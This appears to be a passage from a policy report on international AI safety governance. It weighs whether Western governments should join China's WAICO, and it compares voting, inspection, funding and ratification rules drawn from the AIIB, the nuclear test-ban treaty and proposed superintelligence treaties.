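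Shared standards are also promising, and Canada's late entry to the AIIB is a reason to join the drafting early. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) lists evaluation standards and definitions of AI incidents among the "no brainers" for the British and American institutes to share with other countries. Rivals could even develop common standards for protecting a model's weights without revealing their own security measures, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Such standards would serve rivals' shared interest in keeping terrorists from stealing a powerful model.

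For *testing*, the most useful lesson from the AIIB is that staff settle most questions before the board votes. In a testing body, the people who choose the tests and see the results first could matter more than the members who vote on the final report. The banks offer little guidance on getting access to models. Bessent said in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the United States and China expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That seems a reasonable place to start, because exchanging methods is much easier than exchanging models.

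*Incident reporting* needs more caution. An AI incident system with no reports could be as misleading as the AIIB's empty complaints register. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two qualified for a lower level of alert, and three were discarded. The discarded cases included an alleged plot involving the poison ricin and a military targeting case that fell outside the rules.

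Gomez and colleagues also found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require confirmed harm before a company has to report. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. This seems far too late, because developers can see that someone has copied a model but often can't see what happens to it afterwards. World Health Organization rules work better because they require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose similar treatment for stolen weights, loss of control over a system, and AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

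But good criteria will not make rivals candid with each other. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's anti-terrorism centre shows how awkward it is to share information about terrorism with a government that you blame for it. American accusations of AI theft create a similar difficulty, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), which was published before the US and China agreed on an alert channel.

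The older institutions help least with inspection. The IAEA's inspectors mostly visited countries other than the main rivals, whereas an AI agreement would have to begin with the rivals themselves, and neither could opt out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such an agreement, in which the United States and China would lead the negotiations, try out verification between themselves and then extend it to other countries. The plan would ban training above a strict threshold and monitor chip production.

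The technology for verifying an AI agreement is partly ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit declared data centres today, but the visits are labour-intensive and leave gaps in between. The most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. This matters because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars evading the checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses ways of tracking chips but leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, where we could have learned something from the banks and security forums.

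There is also little political support for such limits. Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's statement is weak evidence that China would admit inspectors, because China risks little by calling for coordination while Washington is refusing global rules.

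*Emergency coordination* may not need an organisation with many members. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to improve its hotline with Washington while refusing to join Intelsat. In September 2026 the United States and China similarly agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning is only useful if the recipient has the authority to act on it, and the company running the system may be able to act faster than either government.

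## Should Western governments join WAICO or work through other forums?

WAICO could help with the easier tasks of an AI safety body, such as setting shared standards, but its agreement gives it no power to test models or inspect data centres. Western governments would therefore gain little safety by joining now. They would probably do better to cooperate with WAICO on individual projects and put most of their effort into other forums. The case for joining is still reasonable, but part of it depends on joining before WAICO's first members have written its rules of procedure.

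### Four ways to deal with WAICO

A Western government has four choices:

- *Full membership* brings one vote in the Council and annual contributions. Leaving takes a year's notice.
- *Observer status* would let officials follow meetings without voting, if the Council's rules allow observers.
- *Single projects* don't require membership, because WAICO can cooperate with other organisations and accept money from outside governments.
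- *Staying out* costs nothing at first, but leaves other countries to write WAICO's rules and standards.

### The case for joining

The best reason to join soon is that a few early members could have a lot of influence. If WAICO started with China, Russia and one other state, and two Western countries then joined, a proposal at a full meeting would need four of the five votes, so the two Western members could block it together. Once all 38 founders had ratified, the same two countries would need twelve allies to block a proposal.

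Western governments may already be too late for this. China signed the agreement on 16 July and took until 6 November to ratify it. A government that began in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would finish around April, and the first three members could adopt the rules before then.

WAICO's equal votes are another attraction. Britain would have as many votes as China, whereas China holds roughly ten times as many shares as Britain in the AIIB. But Laos would also have as many votes as Britain, and China would still have the headquarters and much of the technology that members want.

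Supporters of joining can also argue that Western absence has not stopped China's other institutions. The AIIB grew to 111 approved members without the United States or Japan. It had European members almost from the start, so the New Development Bank is a closer comparison, and it also became a functioning bank. WAICO needs even less from the West, since it has no bonds to sell and can open with three members. A boycott is therefore unlikely to make WAICO fail, so staying out makes sense only if a government has better uses for its diplomats' time.

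### The case against joining

One objection to joining is that Western members would lend WAICO legitimacy and get little in return. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that China wants developing countries to support a vision of AI governance centred on state control. If Britain or Germany joined, positions that members agreed in Shanghai and then took to the UN would look less like China's own.

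However, China can already do much of this without WAICO. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, development and sovereignty by consensus, meaning no Western government blocked it. China and Zambia also chair a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies that works to build AI capacity. If Western governments stayed out of WAICO, China would gain less prestige but would keep its influence at the UN.

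Western members might also be outvoted. If the seven G7 countries joined the 38 founders, they would need nine allies to block a proposal at a full meeting. Western countries could block proposals on their own only if at least 20 joined. Being outvoted would do limited damage, since WAICO does not seem able to bind a member that votes against a decision. Outvoted governments could publish their objections, as India did when the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation condemned Israel, but they would still be helping to fund work they opposed.

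Technology transfer looks like a smaller problem. None of WAICO's listed functions obliges members to hand over technology, and joining would not exempt anyone from American export controls. The United States moved to tighten those controls in November, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. The controls might restrict a Western member that hosted a shared computing project.

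Basu is more worried about technology going from China to other countries. A language model from a Chinese company might censor content about the right to protest wherever people used it, so WAICO's training and matchmaking could spread Chinese political controls. This is plausible, but people adopt Chinese models without WAICO's help. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma across 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

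WAICO's weak safety mandate is the most convincing reason to stay out. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese research institute describes WAICO as a place to coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models and respond to AI attacks across borders. Both would be useful, but neither is among the six functions in the agreement. The Council could add them later, but until it does, a government that joined for safety would mostly be paying for training and trade promotion, which it could support without joining.

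### What has changed since 2015

European governments that applied to the AIIB in March 2015 could still help negotiate its treaty, but WAICO's founders have already signed theirs. A newcomer could influence the rules of procedure and the budget, but changing WAICO's purposes would mean reopening an agreement that 38 governments have accepted.

The commercial argument for joining WAICO is also weaker than it was for the AIIB. Britain saw the AIIB as a source of business for British companies, and the bank's contracts were open to everyone. WAICO's matching platform would probably favour Chinese suppliers, which compete with Western ones.

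American pressure is also more open than it was in 2015, when US officials mostly lobbied allies in private. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan publicly aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The State Department also drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives". ChinaTechNews quotes the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" from the draft. The draft does not mention China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August.

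The letter seems meant to protect Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and supply chains that began in December 2025. The group's seven founders include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and 25 countries have signed its declaration. It is unclear how far Washington would act on its warning if an ally joined WAICO.

Washington could do little to punish allies that bought AIIB shares, but it also has more ways to punish them now because many countries depend on American chips and AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. The restriction was unrelated to WAICO, and there is no public sign that Washington would cut off countries that join, but an allied government would have to consider the possibility.

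### Countries that join several forums

Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed WAICO's agreement and kept their ties to Western-led bodies. Brazil belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, and Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Indonesia belongs to BRICS and has applied to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. These governments have little reason to choose a side, because they can get training from China, testing methods from Britain and chips from the United States.

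The direct benefits of WAICO are modest so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. Xi offered the places to developing countries in general, so a government might not need to join WAICO to receive some.

India's World calls this behaviour "forum shopping". It makes a global consensus harder to reach, but it lets different groups try different approaches. The American letter is partly right, because a small ministry with a few AI experts can't contribute much to five organisations at once. A government could also choose the forum with the weakest rules. But overlapping membership has one clear advantage for safety, which is that Kenyan officials could bring the network's testing methods to WAICO even if no Western government joined.

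India has been more cautious. It helped to found the AIIB and the New Development Bank and later joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, yet it is the only founding BRICS member outside WAICO. It sent fairly senior officials to the Shanghai conference in July. According to India's World, India stayed out of WAICO because of worries about Chinese influence in critical technologies and because of its relations with China. WAICO's voting rules may also have mattered, since the other members could outvote India there, whereas it can block decisions in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

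India has stayed out of WAICO, but some of its start-ups still begin with advanced American models and later switch to cheaper Chinese ones. Home-grown alternatives may take a while, since the government allocated 20 billion rupees to AI in the year to March 2026 but spent only 3.79 billion. China also plans to expand WAICO through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. India belongs to both and will have to respond. Its experience suggests that a country can stay outside WAICO and keep talking to it, but that staying out does little to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

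### What can the other forums do?

Western governments already have several other places to discuss AI. The table compares them with WAICO.

| Forum | Do the United States and China both take part? | How it decides | Can it examine a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts serve as individuals, not for governments | Its 40 members produce a report that recommends no policies | No |
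| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to both | Two co-chairs summarise the discussion | No |
| US-China dialogue | Yes, and nobody else does | Both governments must agree | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Only the United States | Institutes agree on joint work | Yes, but closed models need the developer's help |
| AI summits | Both have attended | Governments choose whether to sign a statement | No |
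| Council of Europe convention | The United States signed it, but China did not | Countries that ratify meet to review it | No |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Both are in the G20, but there is no agreement yet | Not settled, though the G20 works by consensus | Not yet, but the plan includes independent checks |
| WAICO | Only China | Consensus, or two-thirds of votes if that fails | No |

No forum in the table that can examine a model includes both the United States and China. Joining WAICO would not change this, because the United States would still be outside it and WAICO would still have no testers.

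*The UN panel and dialogue.* The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, a draft of the rules for both bodies, gives the panel the job of analysing existing research, so the panel can report that a type of model is dangerous only after someone else has tested it. The draft gives the Global Dialogue up to two days a year, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July. Like WAICO, both bodies cover only civilian AI. Their great advantage is that China would have difficulty dismissing their work as Western, because it calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. The draft would let the General Assembly reconsider both bodies in its session beginning in September 2027, when governments could ask for more than summaries of existing research.

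The US-China dialogue is the most important alternative, because an agreement on limits would have to begin with these two countries. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold it, according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining ground, particularly after WAICO's launch. The dates don't support this very well, since the two presidents had agreed to talk two months before WAICO's signing.

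The US-China talks have produced little detail so far. The United States kept chip export controls out of its proposal for an incident alert system, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The omission probably made agreement easier, but these controls are the subject China cares about most. In November, Trump said he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced models, but EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list them. Other governments are not part of these talks and would have to rely on Washington to raise their concerns.

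The network of AI safety institutes has the technical skills that the other forums lack, but it has no Chinese member. Western governments could reduce this problem without changing the membership by having their institutes invite Chinese testers to repeat the institutes' work on open models.

Britain hosted the first AI summit in 2023, followed by South Korea, France and India. The United States and China both signed the 2023 declaration on AI risks, but the United States refused to sign the statement in Paris two years later. By the New Delhi summit in 2026, American officials were mainly promoting American chips and software. The summits are useful for bringing leaders together, but they now focus less on safety and have no permanent staff to follow up on promises.

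The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States signed it that day. It requires countries to make sure that AI respects human rights, which WAICO's purposes omit, as well as democracy and the rule of law. But it is a poor tool for controlling the most dangerous systems, because it leaves supervision to national authorities and lets countries exempt national security.

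### Britain's plan and the American objection

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to get agreement on AI. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is somewhat risky because Britain would be asking others to accept checks that its own law does not yet require.

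The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil and Indonesia, so an agreement there would cover nearly every government discussed here. But *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust. The G20 can't compel anyone, though the wording it agrees on often influences national regulators.

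Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did with financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by *Politico*. The comparison is optimistic because Brown's colleagues had just watched their banks collapse and wanted new rules, whereas Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Enikos reports that Britain will begin by seeking consensus on technical standards. That is a sensible start, since standards need no new organisation and existing safety institutes could do the testing.

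Britain has also presented itself as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). China may doubt this because Britain is a founder of Pax Silica. Joining WAICO might make Britain look more neutral, but it would also annoy the United States just when Britain needed its agreement. Offering WAICO a role in developing the standards would show good faith with less diplomatic risk.

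EU governments have less need for an international body to write rules for them, because the EU already has binding rules in its AI Act. They have more reason to want other countries to adopt compatible ones. The popularity of "digital sovereignty" in both Brussels and Beijing won't easily bring them together, because they use the term differently. European officials mostly mean control over their own data and infrastructure, while China also means that other governments should not interfere in how a state governs its technology.

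### Which projects, and when to reconsider

The Chinese institute quoted earlier lists six areas where it thinks cooperation with the United States is still possible, including AI that could help make biological weapons, common technical standards, and training in developing countries. Standards and training suit WAICO best because they match its existing functions. A Western safety institute could, for example, teach officials from WAICO's members to test the open models their governments already use. This would spread useful skills without revealing any closed model, and show whether WAICO's staff were easy to work with. Biological weapons are more urgent, but the most sensitive tests belong in a much smaller group.

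A small Western country could reasonably decide to join anyway. It would risk little more than its contributions and some American irritation, and it could tell its allies what happens inside. The case for joining would be much stronger for all Western governments if WAICO set up a testing centre and China gave the centre access to advanced Chinese models. Western members could then learn things about Chinese AI that they can't learn from outside.

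## What membership and voting rules would suit an AI safety body?

An AI safety body would probably work best with separate rules for what its experts can publish and what its members must do. Governments would not vote on scientific findings, but new limits on AI would need the agreement of both frontier states, the United States and China. The body would still be weak if either state refused to cooperate, though the other voting rules governments might choose look worse.

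### One finding under four voting rules

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A body has 40 members. The United States and China each hold 26 percent of the weighted votes, and the other 38 members share the remaining 48 percent. The body's testers find that a new Chinese model can help someone make a biological weapon, and China doesn't want the finding to come out. (An American model would raise the same problem with the two powers reversed.)

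| Rule | What publishing the finding needs | Who can block it | What the rule mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | Any one of the 40 members | Capacity |
| Two-thirds, one vote each | 27 members | Any 14 members | Reliance |
| Two-thirds of members plus three-quarters of weighted votes | 27 members holding at least 75% of weighted votes | China alone, the United States alone, or any 14 members | Independence |
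| Split rule | No vote | No government | Capacity to act on the finding |

If the body decided by consensus, China could block a report by objecting to it, or a friendly government could object on its behalf. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has the same weakness. When the body published nothing, outsiders would also be unable to tell whether a model was safe or a report had been blocked.

If each of the 40 governments had one vote and publication required a two-thirds majority, China would need 13 others to block it. That would put China in a much weaker position, but governments are poor judges of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Whatever the result, outsiders would suspect them of voting with their allies or technology suppliers. A frontier state that lost the vote could also withhold its next model from the testers.

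The double majority resembles the AIIB's rule for major decisions. Without China, the other members have 74 percent of the weighted votes, one point short of the threshold, so the two states that the body most needs to examine could each veto what it published. Both vetoes would end if new members joined with votes equal to 4 percent of the current total, so both powers would have a reason to keep applicants out.

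A voting formula that would give the United States and China equal weight is also hard to find. If votes were proportional to computing power, for example, the United States would have about five times as many as China. Negotiators who want both countries to have a veto would do better to name them in the treaty.

Under the split rule, the experts publish the finding without asking governments. A binding duty, such as a ban on releasing models with this ability, needs the support of 27 members, including both the United States and China. For binding duties, this is almost the same as the double majority, under which nothing could pass without both powers. China could stop the body from acting on the finding, but the finding about the model would still be public.

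Another option is to keep weighted voting but bar each state from voting on its own models. Without China's votes, 74 points remain and a proposal needs 55.5 of them. The 38 members other than the United States have only 48, so the United States would still have a veto, but it would be unlikely to use it to protect a Chinese model. The rule would stop each power from blocking decisions about its own models, but it would leave those decisions largely to its rival, and neither seems likely to accept that.

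### How experts can publish without a vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates findings from decisions in roughly this way. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), a technical secretariat runs a worldwide monitoring system, analyses the data and reports it. An executive council of 51 governments decides what to do about a suspected violation. An inspection needs at least 30 votes, so no single government can block it but any 22 can.

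The treaty has not taken effect, so nobody can carry out inspections under it. But a preparatory commission in Vienna already operates more than 300 monitoring stations, and the system detected all six North Korean nuclear tests (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026).

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly exploding a nuclear device at its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, executive secretary of the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, responded that its monitoring system had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were well below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the system can identify a cause with confidence. The data confirmed that something had happened but not that it was a nuclear test, which was awkward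 for both governments. China denied the accusation without commenting on the events. If Floyd's statement had needed either government's vote, it might never have been released. But only an inspection could have settled the matter, and the commission had no right to carry one out.

An AI safety body would have a harder job because testers can't fully examine a closed model from outside, whereas a station in Kazakhstan can detect an explosion in China. A state with frontier models could therefore let the experts publish whatever they liked but deny them access to the models. The founding treaty could discourage this by requiring access before anyone knows the results, and by letting the experts name any government or company that refuses.

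The experts would have to keep the most dangerous details of their tests secret. Governments would be tempted to use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings, so the experts should decide what to withhold. They should also serve as individuals for fixed terms, as members of the UN panel do. If each government could replace its own expert at will, governments would in effect be voting again.

### What existing proposals recommend

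The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink and destroy humanity. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an executive council would decide by consensus, initially with only the United States and China as members. Either country could also veto decisions of the technical body responsible for monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft starts with these two because they lead the world in AI by a substantial margin.

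An inspection of a suspected secret site also needs consensus, so on a two-member council the suspected country could block its own inspection. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve, in writing and on site, any training run above a fairly low threshold. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to both governments, which would make their own checks.

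A closely related draft takes nearly the opposite approach. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online companion to MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and all member states would elect the other ten. A majority could order an inspection, which would take eight votes if everyone attended, so the ten elected members could send inspectors into an American data centre even if all five permanent members objected.

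The permanent seats are an odd choice for an AI safety body because they guarantee places to Russia, Britain and France but not to the Netherlands or South Korea, which matter more for making advanced chips.

Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style AGI project would give the United States 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Their combined 67 percent is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. If every share carried a vote, the founders could make any major decision without the other members, and the United States could block any of them by itself. Enforcing the project's rules counts as a major decision, so the United States could block action against itself, but China could not do the same.

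| Body | Who decides | Who can block alone? | What an inspection or enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China coalition (proposed) | Both powers | Either power | Agreement of both |
| International Superintelligence Agency (proposed) | 15 governments, mostly by majority | Nobody, except on treaty amendments | 8 votes if all attend |
| Intelsat-style AGI project (proposed) | Governments, in proportion to shares | The United States | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
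| Test ban organisation (treaty not in force) | Council of 51 governments | Nobody | 30 votes |
| WAICO | All members, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Nobody, at a well-attended meeting | No inspections |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* also describes a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for an international AI safety agency, and one by Miotti and Wasil for a UN treaty with an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research.

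Both MIRI-related drafts are cautious about publishing test results. Member governments may receive a summary, and the head of the technical staff can release details when doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That bar is so high that a model that could help terrorists kill a million people might not meet it. It would be better to publish results by default, except for dangerous technical details.

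The drafts go further in emergencies, letting the head of the technical staff tighten the limits on AI training immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This is a useful compromise between a finding and a permanent duty, because it gives the experts some power when governments are too slow. However, either government on the two-member council could let the change lapse by withholding its approval.

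None of these designs is close to adoption. The summary of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as published in conference proceedings in July 2026, acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Would the powers join without a veto?

A veto can protect offenders. Even under the split rule, China could stop the other 39 members from imposing any duty in response to the finding about its model. The usual defence of the veto is that the powers would not join without one. MIRI accepts much of this argument in its draft, since it expects powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

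The historical evidence is mixed. The Soviet Union joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without a veto, but the agency's board could not impose inspections on it. The test ban talks are more relevant because inspectors could have gone to the powers' own territory. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes inspections as a decisive issue for China. The United States wanted China's signature and accepted the 30-vote rule, which requires only four votes more than a bare majority. By signing, China agreed on paper that other governments could vote to inspect it, but it never ratified the treaty, so it is unclear whether it would have let the inspectors in.

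It therefore seems worth accepting a veto over new duties, but not over inspections. A state can refuse a limit before agreeing to it, but if it could then refuse every inspection, other members would have little reason to trust its promise. A threshold like the test ban's, about 24 votes in the 40-member example, would discourage frivolous inspections without letting either power block one alone. An inspection veto does less damage in an agreement between two countries, because a refusal would warn the other country, which could then leave.

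Countries without advanced AI complain instead about their lack of influence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues that some major countries can dominate international agendas or abandon them, while developing countries face heavy compliance burdens and have hardly any influence on decisions. It cites an index in which only 6 of 40 countries had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety.

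The split rule partly addresses this complaint, since any 14 members could block a new duty. They still could not impose one on the United States or China, so the arrangement would be unequal, which seems hard to avoid while those two countries have most of the technology.

### When should the treaty take effect?

WAICO needs only three ratifications to start, so it can begin without the countries that matter most for safety. The test ban treaty has the opposite problem, because it takes effect only when all 44 states on a list have ratified it. Thirty-five have done so, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

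By August 2025, 178 countries had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Tonga has since become the last Pacific island country to ratify, but this brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga isn't one of the countries whose ratification is required.

The list exists mainly because China, Russia and Britain insisted that the treaty bind India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. The chairman of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, settled on 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the disarmament conference negotiating the treaty. India saw the clause as an attempt to force it to join. At one bad-tempered meeting, the British ambassador reportedly said India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and India's ambassador replied, in effect,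 that India was no longer a colony.

India then blocked consensus at the conference, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. There, 158 countries voted in favour and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a retrospective from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The vote could not remove India from the list, so India kept a veto over a treaty it had rejected. India might have stayed out anyway, since it also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date.

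Two of the three governments that insisted on the strict rule have since helped keep the treaty from taking effect. China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. President Clinton had signed the treaty, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

Ramaker had proposed that if the strict condition was not met within five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference. The conference could then have brought the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected this compromise. Under it the treaty would very probably be in force today, but inspectors still could not visit Lop Nor, because China would not be a member. A low threshold can get an organisation started, but it does not create power over states that stay out.

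A long list of required ratifiers also makes failure much more likely. If each of 44 states had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10 percent (0.95^44). For two states, it would be about 90 percent. In practice, governments respond to one another's decisions, as Russia's withdrawal shows, and the chance that the United States or China would ratify strict AI limits today is far below 95 percent. Still, each state added to the list is another government that can hold up the treaty.

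An AI safety body could avoid both problems by dividing its treaty in two. The part on research, standards and testing could take effect once any twenty states, say, had ratified it. A separate protocol on limits and inspections would require ratification by the United States and China, but by no other named country. Either power could then delay the limits, but limits that left out one of them would achieve little. Inspections would also need the main chipmaking countries to take part, but naming them in the protocol would let each bargain over its ratification, so their participation would be better negotiated separately.

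A preparatory commission could start the technical work before either part took effect. The nuclear test ban's commission has been useful for decades under this arrangement, but the arrangement is precarious. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring. The practice of not testing is also under strain, as the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume tests (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

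### Who should belong, and from when?

Any state should be able to join the research and standards work. Members that want to vote on limits should first declare their large data centres and agree to inspections. Otherwise governments could vote for duties they don't intend to accept themselves.

The test ban treaty doesn't allow expulsion, but a member that owes two years' contributions normally loses its vote. The same rules would suit an AI safety body, because expelling a country would end any access inspectors had there.

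Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would be very unlikely to accept it as a member state. MIRI's draft points out that Taiwan, though not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already admits nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

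A small founding group can agree faster, but if it consisted only of the United States and China, later members would have to accept rules that those two governments had written for themselves. MIRI's draft would let the council invite other countries to its debates, but not to vote. If many countries founded the part that does research and only a few founded the part that sets limits, other countries would have some influence from the start, and the hardest negotiation would not depend on all of them.

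Council seats raise a similar problem, because the countries that matter most in AI may change. The test ban treaty handles this well by reserving at least a third of each region's seats for states that stand out for their nuclear capabilities, monitoring stations, expertise or contributions. An AI safety body could reserve seats based on computing power and testing expertise. The two powers would then almost always have seats, and a country that caught up could earn one without an amendment.

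### Seat, leadership, money and staff

The headquarters should be outside both frontier states, since the host country tends to gain influence over the staff. Vienna is the obvious candidate because the IAEA and the test ban commission are already there, so the city has plenty of people who know how to run inspections.

The test ban treaty gives its director-general a four-year term, renewable once. A single longer term might be better for an AI body, because a head who hopes for reappointment has a reason not to offend either power. Neither power alone should be able to dismiss the head. MIRI's draft seems to prevent this, since the council would need consensus for a dismissal and the 15-member agency would need a two-thirds vote.

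Funding rules could also give a member an effective veto. Under MIRI's draft, the council's members would pay the whole regular budget, so if the two powers paid equal shares, either could halve it by withholding its money. The rival draft guards against this better by having all members pay on a scale based on the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling.

Capping each country's contribution at 15 percent of the budget would make the body much harder to threaten by withholding money. If a country paying 15 percent stopped, the others could fill the gap by paying about 18 percent more each (15 ÷ 85). If it had been paying 26 percent, they would have to pay 35 percent more. Under the cap, smaller countries would pay somewhat more in normal years than their economic weight suggests.

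The test ban treaty puts competence and integrity first in hiring staff and admits only citizens of member states. An AI safety body that hired purely on expertise might hire mostly former employees of American companies. It could limit any one nationality to a third of each testing team, and bar staff from working on their former employers' models for a few years. It should also refuse staff who remain on a government's payroll. These rules would exclude some good candidates, but even unproven doubts about staff can do a lot of damage, as the allegations about party influence inside the AIIB show.

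### Companies and countries that want to leave

The body would need cooperation from AI companies but should not give them votes. Forethought's project would let companies invest and share the profits without voting. That may suit a project that builds AI, but a safety body should not depend on money from the companies it tests, so it should not copy WAICO's rule allowing corporate donations.

A company should have a few weeks to correct factual errors in a draft finding, but no right to stop publication. It would also need strong protection for its trade secrets. The test ban treaty requires inspectors to use the least intrusive methods that are still effective, and a similar rule would make access easier to negotiate.

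A year's notice of withdrawal, as in WAICO, is enough for a research body. Leaving an agreement that sets limits on AI is more dangerous, because a government might leave in order to train a prohibited model. Both MIRI-related drafts also require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A government would probably ignore this requirement if it believed its supreme interests were at stake, and the requirement might deter governments that took it seriously from ever joining.

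Keeping inspectors in place during the notice period would be more realistic and would give other members a year to prepare. The drafts also mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. This would make leaving much less attractive, but each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch during an unrelated crisis.
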